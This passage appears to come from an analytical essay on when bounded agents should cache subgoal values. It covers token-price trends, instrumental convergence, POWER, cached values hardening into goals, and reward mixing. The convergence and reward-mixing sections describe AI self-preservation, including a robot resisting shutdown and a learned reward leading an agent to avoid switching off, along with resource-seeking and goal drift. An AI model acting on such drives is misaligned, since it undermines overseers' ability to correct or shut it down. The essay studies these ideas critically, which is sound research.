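If the world changes but the goal doesn't, there may be no message to classify. *Evaluating Temporal Semantic Caching and Workflow Optimization in Agentic Plan-Execute Pipelines* (2026) points out that a cache can't detect an outdated answer by comparing only the wording of requests. Requiring a closer match doesn't solve this, because the answer to the same question can change.

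### Would cheaper computation make caching unnecessary?

Cheaper computation reduces S, the planning cost that each reuse avoids, if the agent keeps doing the same tasks. S may not fall if the agent moves on to harder ones.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of reaching a given score on science and mathematics tests fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Their estimate for programming is similar, but so uncertain that the price may not have fallen. Over the same period, the cost of running the best model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The best models were larger and used more tokens to reason. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better answer takes 100 times as much computation, the better answer costs ten times as much as the old one did.

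More recent data show a slower decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the list price per token, adjusted for model capability, fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 10 to 59 percent, and there was no clear fall during 2026. Nearly all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. The price of a given model fell by only 7 percent a year, so an agent that keeps using the same model saves almost as much per reuse as before.

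Zhu found no clear fall in the quality-adjusted cost of completing a task, but had token counts from only one period. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that this cost has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's figures cover too few of the same models to test that estimate.

To see how prices affect caching, suppose the household robot pays for its planning by the token and the loss from a stale value stays the same. If tokens become k times cheaper, S, m and B all shrink by a factor of k, and the break-even formula becomes

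**break-even N = B / (S − m − kqL)**

Here S, m and B are the original costs. Dividing the price of computation by k has the same effect on the break-even point as multiplying the loss from every mistake by k. With the earlier figures for the value of charge, the robot breaks even after 3.7 uses at the original token price, 6 at a fifth of that price and 30 at a tenth. If the token price falls by a factor of more than 11.25, the robot should always plan afresh.

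If the value never goes stale, a lower price doesn't change the break-even point, because the cost of building the cache falls as fast as the saving per use. The total saving still shrinks, so the cache may no longer be worth an engineer's time to maintain.

Harder tasks have the opposite effect. If planning, lookups and building all took three times as much computation, with the same number of points deducted per unit of computation, the robot would break even after 3.4 uses, and its net gain over 95 uses would rise from 749 points to 2,399.

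For a value that the robot refreshes on a schedule, the minimum rate of use rises in proportion to k. The robot had to use the value of charge at least once every five days for caching to break even. If planning and refreshing each took a tenth as much computation, it would have to use the value at least twice a day. The robot could then refresh the value more often, but planning afresh would become even more attractive.

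Token prices also leave out waiting time. A plan that takes half a minute to generate delays the user even if the tokens are free. Cheaper tokens remove this part of S only if answers also arrive sooner.

Caches whose contents can't go stale should remain useful longest. One example is *context caching*, in which a provider stores the internal results of processing a text and reuses them when the same model receives exactly the same opening text. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that, for agents working on programming tasks at a low reasoning setting, reused text made up 90 percent of the tokens but only 27 percent of the cost. These figures imply that a reused token cost about a tenth as much as a new one, and that the same work would have cost 3.4 times as much without the discount. Since the stored results depend only on the text and the model, q is zero, and a fall in token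 prices reduces the saving without turning it into a loss.

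## When is it worth caching the value of resources, information and continued operation?

A stored plan for one kind of request is useful only while such requests keep coming. *Convergent means* are useful for a very wide range of goals. The usual examples are resources, information and continued operation. Whether the household robot is carrying laundry or rubbish, it needs to have charge, to know which doors are open, and to stay switched on.

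Convergent means, such as resources, information and continued operation, seem ideal for caching for three reasons, though all three need qualifying, especially the last. First, many tasks share them, and the chance that the next task needs one is a sum over all of those tasks, so N should be high. Second, their value depends on what they make possible later, so working it out takes a long search, and S should be high. Third, they stay useful when the goal changes, so q should be low.

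### Where the premise comes from

The idea that the same means serve most goals comes from two works on advanced AI. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of a chess-playing robot. Once switched off, the robot plays no more games, so being switched off is very bad by its own standard, and it will act to prevent this. Omohundro also expects such systems to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal.

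Bostrom (2012) called this the *instrumental convergence thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list is self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology, and resources. He treats the value of information as part of better thinking.

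The agents in both authors' arguments reason from a goal to the means instead of using stored values, and Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to do this more reliably. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People file tax returns because not filing would get in the way of many of their aims, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Unlike the taxpayer, an agent with a cached value gives weight to the means without working out the reason again.

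Bostrom and Omohundro do discuss one decision about storage. According to Bostrom, an agent has a reason to delete part of its utility function (the numbers that represent how much it wants each outcome) if storing or processing that part takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that it will ever make a difference. Omohundro makes the same point in his talk but thinks such cases unlikely. The same reasoning applies to the robot's umbrella, whose value is needed too rarely to be worth storing.

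### What holds for most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the premise. Its agent acts in a *Markov decision process*, which has finite sets of states and actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function assigns a number to each state. The agent isn't bounded, because it always follows the best policy for its reward function and the model leaves out the computation this takes.

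Turner and colleagues define what holds for "most" goals by shuffling which state gets which reward in a reward function. An action tends to be optimal if it is better than the alternative in at least as many of the shuffled versions as it is worse. Suppose the robot must end up in one of three permanent states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the yard. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in two of them, so avoiding it is optimal in the other four. With 100 possible end states, being switched off would be best in only 1 percent of the shuffles.

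The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over unlimited time, so only where they end up matters. Another result holds however much the agent discounts the future. An action tends to be optimal if the options it leaves include an exact copy of those the alternative leaves, but few environments have this symmetry. The claim that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources is only a conjecture, and it concerns agents that give almost full weight to the distant future. Turner and colleagues also caution that the policies real systems learn are rarely optimal.

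They measure the general usefulness of a state s with a quantity called POWER:

**POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]**

V\*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onward, and R(s) is the reward in s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E is an average over reward functions, and γ is the discount factor. The fraction at the front turns a long-run total into an average per step. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can't leave has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can choose between staying and moving to one other state for good, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random rewards.

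A caching agent might store a state's POWER, because it is a single value averaged over many goals. But the option with the higher POWER is not always the better choice for most goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3, yet north-east is the best choice for two thirds of reward functions. An agent that relied on POWER would always go north and would usually be wrong, though not necessarily by much.

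A state's usefulness also depends on what the agent knows how to do there. In another example, a state on the right leads to three destinations, but reaching two of them requires one exact action each from an astronomically large set. A state on the left leads to only two destinations, and half the actions lead to each. An optimal agent has more options on the right, while an agent that learns by trial and error in practice has more on the left.

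Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about, which rises as the agent learns. In this example, with rewards between 0 and 1, it starts at 0.5 (the average of one random reward), rises to 0.75 (the average of the best of three) and ends at 0.83 (the average of the best of five). A value stored on the first day would soon be far too low, even though the environment and the range of goals had not changed.

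### Gallow's objection

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that random goals don't favour survival or resources in particular. The paper imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we choose at random from all possible desires. This means that

- we expect Sia to like every possible world equally
- she is as likely to like a world more than expected as to like it less by the same amount
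- how much she likes one world tells us nothing about how much she likes another.

Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is then just as likely to prefer option A to option B as to prefer B to A. For example, A could be staying switched on and B could be shutting down.

When Sia has more than two options or faces several decisions in a row, random desires bias her toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or allow more choices later. But this bias means only that she is more likely to choose an option than she would be if all options were equally likely. In one illustration with three options, the chances are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

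A bias towards having more choices can work against survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. All else being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly because their models let agents care about different things. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent cares only about which states it visits. Gallow also lets Sia care about which action she takes, so she might dislike taking time away from her work to gather resources, even if she ends up in the same state.

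Gallow's third condition is doubtful for real agents. A robot that values a tidy kitchen will probably value most worlds in which the kitchen is tidy, so its desires for similar worlds won't be independent. Goals structured this way might share means that random goals don't.

Another of Gallow's objections, which matters more for caching, is that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help many people with their aims, but most of them have better uses for the time it would take to become one. If Sia's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would only delay the delivery.

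Gallow also points out that more options require more deliberation. For a bounded agent, this can be a large disadvantage. If the robot plans four steps ahead, a fourth option at each step increases the number of paths from 81 to 256.

### Useful for most goals, but not for this agent

Gallow and Turner et al. compare possible goals, but N counts one particular agent's uses, so goals the agent will never have don't increase it, however many there are.

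Suppose a full battery would help the robot with 90 of 100 conceivable errands. The other ten are jobs at a workbench with a wall socket, and the family asks for those 95 percent of the time. The robot then needs the value of a full battery on at most five of every 100 errands it is given. In the earlier example, it needed a route across one family's yard on 55 of 100 errands, even though that route is useless for nearly all conceivable goals.

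Turner and colleagues count every shuffled reward function equally, but they acknowledge that some are more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to specify a good one.

The difference is smaller for a general-purpose agent that receives a wide mix of tasks from many people. Even then, the agent may use a resource often but rarely need to know its value. A robot with a permanent power cable uses electricity on every task but never has to decide whether to charge, so N is zero. An agent with only one final goal can also have a high N. A chess robot that plays thousands of games on battery power may have to decide before each game whether to charge.

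### Resources

The household robot needs the value of charge on about 95 of 100 errands, and each fresh plan takes 10 points, so N and S are both high. Staleness depends on how much of the resource the agent already has.

Suppose the robot can collect spare batteries. The first earns it 8 points a week by preventing interruptions, the second adds 3, the third adds 0.5, and any others add nothing. Keeping each one charged takes 1 point a week, so the robot should keep two. If it cached 8 as the value of a battery after getting the first and never updated it, it would go on collecting batteries, losing half a point a week on the third and a full point on each one after that.

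Each battery the robot gets makes the next one worth less, so the robot makes this cached value stale by acting on it. The refresh rule gives the wrong schedule here because it assumes that the value changes at a rate that doesn't depend on the agent's choices. The robot would do better to store a separate value for each number of spares, which takes only a few entries and a check of how many spares are on the shelf.

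Bostrom argues that an advanced agent might never have enough resources, even if its goal seems very limited. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made exactly 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as nothing else had a higher expected value.

A bounded agent should check its work only when the check is worth the effort. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a mistake that would lose 40 points, and each check has a 90 percent chance of catching the mistake if it is still there. The first check is worth 0.01 × 40 × 0.9 = 0.36 points, and the second is worth 0.036. If the effort of a check is equivalent to losing 0.1 points, the agent should stop after one. An agent that cached the value of the first check and used it for every later one would keep checking indefinitely.

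Bostrom also describes agents for which gathering resources may not be worthwhile. Some lack the technology to acquire resources easily or to turn them into something useful. Others arrive after competitors have taken what was available. A stored value for resources in general would be too high for both kinds of agent.

### Information

Bostrom points out that, to an agent that values knowledge only as a means, information is worth something only if it might change a decision. The same is true of the value of perfect information in Keramati's rule. In formal models, information never has a negative value, but acquiring and storing it can take more effort than it is worth.

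*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that advanced systems will seek information through trade, spying, break-ins and better sensors. Nearly every task requires some information, so the need for it recurs constantly. But an agent that cached a single value for all information would treat the pattern of the wallpaper as being as worth knowing as whether the garden gate is open, even when only the gate matters to its task.

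Suppose the robot must decide before each errand whether to glance out of the window, and loses 1 point each time it does. On 20 of 100 errands, the weather might change what the robot does, and the glance is worth 6 points on average. The other 80 errands are all indoors, so the glance is worth nothing. The average value of a glance is therefore 1.2 points, which is more than the 1 point lost, so a robot that stores this average will look before every errand. The 80 unnecessary glances lose it an average of 0.8 points per errand over all 100 errands.

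Recalculating the value of a glance for each errand can take more effort than that. The robot has to make three plans, one for rain, one for sunshine and one for not knowing. With k possible answers, it needs k + 1 plans. If each plan takes 0.5 points, recalculating takes 1.5 points, and using the stored average is better by 0.7 points per errand. If each plan takes 0.2 points, recalculating takes 0.6 points and is better by 0.2.

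Storing two values is better than either method. The robot can store 6 points for outdoor errands and zero for indoor ones, since telling them apart takes almost no effort. It then makes no unnecessary glances and does no extra planning.

Once the robot knows the weather, looking again a minute later is worth almost nothing. The robot should therefore use its stored value for looking only when it doesn't know the weather. To do this, it needs a record of what it knows and how recently it found out, which adds to the lookup cost, m.

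Information can also lose its value permanently when an agent's circumstances change. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain because it no longer has much information to process. Similarly, a robot that the family bolts to a workbench no longer needs to know which corridors are clear. An agent that can rely on expert advice may also need less knowledge of its own.

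### Continued operation

Almost every task requires the agent to keep running until the task is done. According to Bostrom, an agent has an instrumental reason to survive if its goal extends into the future and it could help achieve that goal by still existing then. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy.

An agent may often have to decide whether to take small risks, though it may rarely have to decide whether to let someone switch it off. Suppose using the stairs gives the robot a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling and breaking permanently, and a safer route lowers its score by 0.3 points compared with the stairs. The robot earns 10 points per errand. With 50 errands left, continued operation is worth 500 points, so the risk of falling loses the robot 0.5 points on average and it should take the safer route. With ten errands left, the risk loses it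 only 0.1 points on average, so it should take the stairs.

The safer route stops being the better choice when 30 errands are left. If the robot stored the value of 500 and never updated it, it would keep taking the safer route and lose about 4.4 points in total over those last 30 errands. This loss is small because the safer route takes little extra effort. It would be larger if the robot gave up more to avoid each risk.

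The robot can keep a running average of its reward per errand, much as the animal in Keramati's rule tracks its reward per unit of time, and multiply that average by the number of errands left to get the 500. The average is worth caching because it takes many errands to learn and seldom changes much. Caching the value of continued operation as well would save only one multiplication.

This value also depends on how much weight the agent gives to the future. If each later errand counts for a fraction γ of the one before, and the robot could go on indefinitely, all the errands after the current one are together worth 10γ/(1 − γ) points. That is 990 points if γ is 0.99, 90 if it is 0.9, and 10 if it is 0.5. A value learned by an agent that plans for the long term would be far too high for one that gives most weight to the next few errands.

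A program that answers one request and then stops has no later chance to use a stored value, so it can't make up for the effort of building one. Its designers could build the value once and give it to every copy of the program, so that it gets used more often. But if each copy answers only one request, continued operation is worth nothing to it once it has answered.

A task can also require the robot to stop. For example, an engineer may ask it to return to its dock and switch off so that she can replace a part. Suppose one task in 20 ends like this, and a robot that stays on delays the repair and loses 40 points. Relying on the cached value of continued operation then loses an average of 2 points per task. If the robot can find out whether to stop by reading the instruction, it loses only the 0.5 points that reading takes. Caching is then worse by at least 1.5 points per task, so it isn't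 worthwhile however often such decisions arise.

### One number for many tasks

The weakest step in the argument for caching convergent means is the claim that their values rarely go stale. A means can be useful in every task but worth much more in some than in others, so a single stored value won't suit every task, even if the agent calculated it recently.

Suppose charging is worth 12 points in half of the robot's tasks and 2 points in the other half, and the trip to the dock always takes 5 points. If the robot plans afresh for each task, it charges only when charging is worth 12, for an average gain of (12 − 5)/2 = 3.5 points per task, before subtracting the points that planning takes. If it stores the average value of 7 instead, it charges before every task and gains an average of 7 − 5 = 2 points, which is 1.5 points less per task.

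With caching, the robot makes the wrong choice in half of its tasks and loses 5 − 2 = 3 points each time, so q is 0.5 and L is 3 in the payoff formula, and the average loss is 1.5 points per task. Caching is therefore better by 8.5 points per task if planning takes 10 points, but worse by 0.5 if planning takes 1. Both comparisons leave out the effort of building the cache and looking up values.

The loss depends on how many points charging takes as well as on how much its value varies. Using the average loses nothing if charging takes 1 point, because the robot should then charge before both kinds of task, or if it takes 13 points, because the robot should then never charge. The loss is largest, at 2.5 points per task, when charging takes 7 points, the same as the stored average. A rough value is therefore good enough for a means that takes very few or very many points to get.

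A few tasks can also raise the average well above the value in most tasks. If charging is worth 40 points in one task out of ten and 2 points in the rest, the average is 5.8. If charging uses up 5 points, the robot charges before every task and is wrong nine times out of ten, losing 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points per task on average. The POWER example has the same problem, because a choice with a high average value may not be best for most goals.

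If charging is worth 12 before long errands and 2 before short ones, the robot can reduce the loss by storing both values. Suppose it takes 0.5 points to tell how long an errand will be. Storing the second value then gains 1 point per errand, so if that value takes 30 points to build, it breaks even after 30 errands. Storing both values doesn't work if the robot has to plan the whole errand to find out how long it is.

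Turner and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learning system found regularities across the value functions for different goals, which suggests that some states are valuable for many goals. However, a state could be valuable for every goal and still be worth the effort of reaching for only half of them.

### Knowing that something helps, and knowing how much

It takes very little thought to see that convergent means are useful, so an agent that can do this reasoning has little reason to store the conclusion. The whole argument for self-protection in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) is that a robot can't play good chess while it is switched off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily and explains it to his friends.

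In the example above, charging helps with every task but is worth the trip for only half of them, so knowing that it helps isn't enough to choose well. The robot has to know how much it helps, which can take a long search to work out. The size of the benefit is therefore a better candidate for caching than the fact that charging helps. But the size varies more between tasks, so a cached size is more likely to lead to a wrong choice.

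Even a simple conclusion, such as that a robot should charge its battery, can be hard to reach if the benefit lies far in the future. Suppose the battery will run out in ten steps and the robot has three options at each step. If it plans only four steps ahead, it examines 81 endpoints and finds no benefit from charging. Searching all ten steps would mean examining 59,049 endpoints. If the robot instead adds a stored value for battery charge at each endpoint of its four-step search, it can account for the later shortage.

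A stored average may then be better than the short plan that the agent can compute, even though it is worse than a full plan. In the 12-and-2 example, a robot gains nothing if its short search finds no reason to charge, but it gains 2 points per task if it relies on the average. So a planner with a short horizon may benefit from caching the value of a resource even when it is easy to explain why the resource is useful.

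### What the model predicts

None of the works in this section measured recurrence, saving or staleness for convergent means in a trained agent. Turner and colleagues' theorems are about optimal policies, and Gallow's are about ideally rational agents with random desires. Turner and colleagues do cite Atari experiments in which avoiding death helped both an agent trying to finish the game and one trying to satisfy its curiosity. These experiments are evidence that one means can serve different goals, but they don't show how much planning a stored value would save or how often it would be wrong.

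Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, calls the empirical evidence on instrumental goals in advanced AI systems limited. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that resources and continued operation could become useful to an AI system, depending on the system and its constraints, but that not every capable AI must seek power.

The verdicts in this table are predictions of the payoff model, not experimental results.

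| Situation | Main reason | Predicted verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Many long tasks need the same resource, and it is nearly always worth its cost | N and S are high, and qL is low | Cache its value |
| A resource's worth varies between tasks, and planning takes a lot of effort | S is greater than qL | Cache the average, or one value per type of task |
| A resource's worth varies between tasks, and planning takes little effort | qL is greater than S | Plan afresh |
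| The agent already has plenty of the resource, or keeping it takes effort | Each extra unit is worth less | Cache a value for each level of stock |
| Information matters for a recognizable type of task | A simple cue separates useful information from useless | Cache a value for each type of task |
| No later decision will use the information | The information is worth nothing | Neither seek it nor cache a value for it |
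| The agent will run for a long time and often faces small risks | Average reward changes slowly | Cache average reward, and multiply it by the number of tasks left |
| The agent runs for one short episode | N is close to zero | Don't build a cache |
| Some tasks end with the agent stopping, and the instructions make this clear | S is low and L is high | Read the instructions each time |
| The benefit lies beyond the agent's planning horizon | A full search takes too much effort | Cache a value to use where the search stops |

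## Does a cached value that pays become a goal in its own right?

The payoff formula can show that the household robot would do well to store the value of a full battery. It can't show that the robot will come to want a full battery for its own sake. That conclusion needs three separate claims:

1. Caching the value is worthwhile.
2. Training gives the agent such a cache.
3. The cached value persists when it no longer serves the original goal.

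The payoff models cover only whether caching is worthwhile. An agent can still lack a cache that would be worthwhile, or keep one that isn't, as PRODIGY did with rules that slowed it down.

Training produces the cache only if the tasks often require the subgoal and the training method either favours agents that think less or stores values anyway, as model-free learning does. If a designer scores an agent only on its final results and doesn't limit how long it thinks, saving computation doesn't improve the agent's score during training, however much it would later benefit users.

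Whether a cached value outlasts its usefulness depends on whether anything corrects it. In reinforcement learning, experience corrects values but not rewards. Suppose the family moves all of the robot's work to a bench with a wall socket, so a trip to the dock gains nothing and the delay loses 2 points. If the robot has stored 3.5 as the value of charging, and each wasted trip lowers that value by a tenth, it falls below 2 after six trips and the robot stops going. But if a designer had made the 3.5 points part of the reward for charging, a full battery would be a terminal goal. Each trip would still gain a net 1.5 points by the robot's own measure, so more experience would only confirm the habit.

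### When would a bounded agent stop checking?

Under the checking rule, the robot should check a stored value before using it only if q(L − S) > k. With the earlier figures for charge, this means q, the probability that the value is stale, must exceed 1/90. The robot doesn't know q but can estimate it from experience. If it starts by treating every value of q as equally likely, and the stored value then proves correct n times in a row, its estimate of q for the next use is 1/(n + 2). After 88 correct uses, or about three months of daily charging, the estimate falls to 1/90, and checking whether charging is still useful is no longer worthwhile for the sake of the next use.

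The robot should still check the value occasionally, because a value that goes stale often stays stale, so one check protects many later uses. Replacing the effort of recalculating with the effort of a check in the refresh rule gives a best interval of √(2k/(rcL)). If the robot charges once a day and the value changes only once in 10,000 days, it should still check every two weeks. It should stop checking altogether only if a check would take more points than it could save over all the remaining uses.

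Between checks, a cached value and a terminal goal lead to the same behaviour:

| What leads the robot to charge | While charging helps | Just after charging stops helping | Once the robot learns this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh planning, with an up-to-date model | Charges | Stops | Stops |
| Cached value | Charges | Keeps charging | Stops |
| Terminal goal | Charges | Keeps charging | Keeps charging |

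You can't tell which of these explains the robot's behavior if you watch it only during the period when charging is useful. Even if the robot keeps charging for days after the change, it may not have reached its next check.

### Do useful strategies harden into values?

Some writers on AI alignment think the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is confused. On their account, people start with a few early values and develop strategies for achieving them. These strategies become values themselves, which lead to further strategies. They compare these values to the genes that let plants make chlorophyll. Evolution could in principle replace those genes, but so many later genes depend on them that almost any replacement would break something. A "terminal" goal would then be one that is very hard to replace.

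The payoff formula leaves out the work of rebuilding other stored values that depend on the one being corrected. Suppose the robot has calculated 40 other values on the assumption that charging is worth 3.5 points, and would have to rebuild them all, at 30 points each, if it corrected that number. If the wrong number loses 1.5 points per trip, the robot should spend the 1,200 points to correct it only if it expects to make more than 800 more trips. The robot may therefore keep an old value after it stops being useful, but it would still drop that value if the losses were large enough, whereas its reason for keeping a terminal goal would not depend on this calculation.

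One objection to the crystallization view is that people do many dull jobs for years without coming to love them, so long usefulness doesn't seem to be enough to turn a means into an end. People also love some activities from the first try, before these have been of any use. The payoff model suggests a possible reason why dull jobs remain a means. Workers hardly have to think to see why they go to work, so caching would save little computation, and each payday shows them without extra effort whether the job still brings in money. A conjecture from the model is that crystallization is more likely where the link between means and end is long or hard to see.

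Another reply is that instrumental goals depend on beliefs. Someone who eats spinach only for their health will stop if they learn it does them no good, but someone who likes the taste has no such reason to stop. The distinction is useful even if many real goals mix the two.

Experiments give some evidence that AI agents can keep old goals after further training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned to reach a diamond shape in a maze and then trained on a cross. They still preferred diamonds after the second stage. However, the diamond had been a rewarded goal rather than a means to something else, so this doesn't show that a subgoal can become a goal in its own right.

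*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) comes closer. Its agents spent part of a simulation pursuing an instrumental goal, and the researchers then compared each agent's stated goal with the one in its instructions. The longer the instrumental phase, the more the stated goals departed from the instructions. When the researchers put no other pressure on the agents, they stated a changed goal less often, and the changed goal was nearly always a hybrid of the two. However, the agents may have been continuing the pattern of their recent text, which wouldn't require a lasting change in what they value.

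### Goals that stay answerable to something else

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, argue that instrumental and terminal goals differ in more than their origin. Their example is someone who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. It doesn't matter if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but if it melts while the baker is out buying cocoa powder, the cocoa is useless. Getting cocoa therefore comes with unstated constraints, such as not breaking the eggs on the way out.

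A restaurant adds constraints. A chef who bakes a cake for the restaurant's sake doesn't know what the next customers will order, so she has to avoid wasting ingredients. She also has to put the eggs back where the other chefs expect them. Clean plates, counter space and money help with almost every order, so she would keep them available to the others, whereas a chef who cared only about the cake might take them all. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a safer AI might have only instrumental goals like hers, with no terminal goal.

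A commenter objected that the chefs cooperate because they share an end, and that an agent that pursued only means would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots. According to the reply, the agent would do this only where it didn't interfere with other goals, because those constraints are part of each instrumental goal. The reply included a concession that the idea was still a rough picture without a formal definition.

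The constraints on a goal come from the reason for it, and a cached value leaves that reason out. The number 3.5 contains nothing about keeping a parcel dry on the way to the dock. The robot will protect the parcel only if it plans that part afresh or has also stored a value for dry parcels. The agent could also record what a cached value depends on, as in Chowdhury's rule for discarding stale results, to check that the value still serves its purpose. That record adds to the computation needed to build the cache and look values up, so a bounded agent trying to save computation has a reason to leave it out.

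### When value is mixed into reward

The losses can be much larger if part of a subgoal's value ends up in the reward itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show this in an environment with three states:

- a common state, with a reward of 0
- an instrumental goal, with a reward of −1
- a terminal goal, with a large reward, M.

At each step the agent chooses to move or stay. A move out of the common state succeeds with only a small probability ε, so the agent usually waits there a long time. The agent can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, but a move from there always leads to the terminal goal, and from the terminal goal the agent returns to the common state.

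The best policy is always to move, which gives

**best average reward = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)**

If M is 100 and ε is 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which loses 1 point per step.

Suppose a designer mistakenly sets the reward for the instrumental goal to M/20, or 5. A full round then yields 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal yields 5 per step. An agent that maximizes this reward will stay there forever, which is the worst it could do by the true measure.

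Marklund and colleagues define mixing more generally. Apart from changes of scale that don't affect the agent's choices, the mistaken reward is

**r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\***

Here r is the true reward, V\* is the value of each state under the best policy, and β is the degree of mixing. In the example, the instrumental goal is valued 97 points above the common state, almost as high as the terminal goal's 99, because it is only one step from the terminal goal. With a mixture of 5 percent value and 95 percent reward, the instrumental goal gives about 3.9 more mixed reward than the common state, compared with 1.02 per step for full rounds, so the agent stays at the instrumental goal. About 2 percent value in the mixture is enough to make it stay.

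Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, leads to the worst policy if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a 5 percent mixture, their proof holds whenever M is above 3,600 and ε is below 1/60. The example above shows that a much smaller M can also lead to the worst policy.

The result depends on the long wait in the common state, which lets the agent collect the large reward only rarely, while it can collect the small mistaken one at every step. If moves out of the common state succeeded half the time, a round would take four steps. With the same 5 percent mixture, full rounds would then yield about 25 points per step and staying would yield 1.5, so the agent would do what its designer wanted. The agent must also be able to stay at the instrumental goal, or it couldn't keep collecting the mistaken reward. Marklund and colleagues expect problems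 in other environments with these properties, but their theorem covers only this one.

The theorem assumes that the reward already contains value, and doesn't address whether an agent's own cache ever turns into reward. But the paper does describe one way that someone else's instrumental goals can enter an agent's reward. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream because she thinks they are healthier, and an AI assistant that learns from her choices concludes that she enjoys vegetables, so it treats her means as an end. This can happen because standard methods of learning rewards assume that people compare two short sequences of events by the reward in each. If people also count the value of the state where each sequence ends, the method learns a mixture of reward and value. If every comparison is between single steps from the same state, and the comparisons connect all the states, the method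 learns the value function itself, up to a constant.

Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also describe how this could make an agent avoid shutdown. If its designers want it to switch off, and the learned reward also gives credit for steps towards switching off, the agent may stay on to repeat those steps, even though staying on serves no further goal.

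Rewarding a means can help an agent learn faster. One established method rewards the agent for getting closer to the goal and takes the reward back if it retreats, so the agent gains nothing extra by lingering. Evolution may have rewarded means as well. Marklund and colleagues mention this as a common explanation of why people seem to have built-in desires for food and play, which are only indirectly related to reproduction. *human values and agi risk* argues that someone who valued love only as a means to raising children would have to keep working out when it served that purpose, and would often do better to value it for itself and use the attention elsewhere. In the payoff formula, a built-in desire saves the planning and the checks, but the stale loss keeps adding up if circumstances change. For example, a taste for sugar that is useful when food is scarce becomes harmful when food is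 plentiful.

### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a useless object could distract an agent. GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, was told to reach a goal square on a small grid in as few steps as possible. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time.

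In one version, a locked door blocked the way, so the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent. It made few moves that weren't on a shortest path, and 75 percent of those were towards the key. Some wrong moves would be towards the key by chance, so the baseline for that 75 percent is above zero.

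A third version had two equally short paths, one of which passed over a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3 percent of runs, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no other reason to prefer either path. It reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key and 75.5 percent without it, but with only about 100 pairs of runs, this four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

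A stale cached value could explain the model's pull towards the key, but there are other explanations. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress, since keys usually matter in games. A model could learn that from text without ever being rewarded for fetching a key. The prompt also explained that keys unlock doors and told the model to get the key before trying to open one, even on the grids that had no door, so the model may have just followed an instruction that didn't apply. It might also have stored only a response, "go to the key", with no estimate of the key's value.

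The researchers used a low reasoning setting because the model otherwise failed to finish on hard grids. If the pull came from a cached value, more reasoning on easy grids might weaken it, but more reasoning could also weaken it by correcting a misread prompt.

### What a devaluation test would add

The key was useless from the start of each run, so the experiment couldn't show how the model's behaviour changed when a useful object stopped being useful. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes how to adapt the devaluation experiments on rats. Once the agent has learned from the consequences of its actions, the experimenter can either announce that the outcome no longer has value or, in a separate phase, stop rewarding it without saying so.

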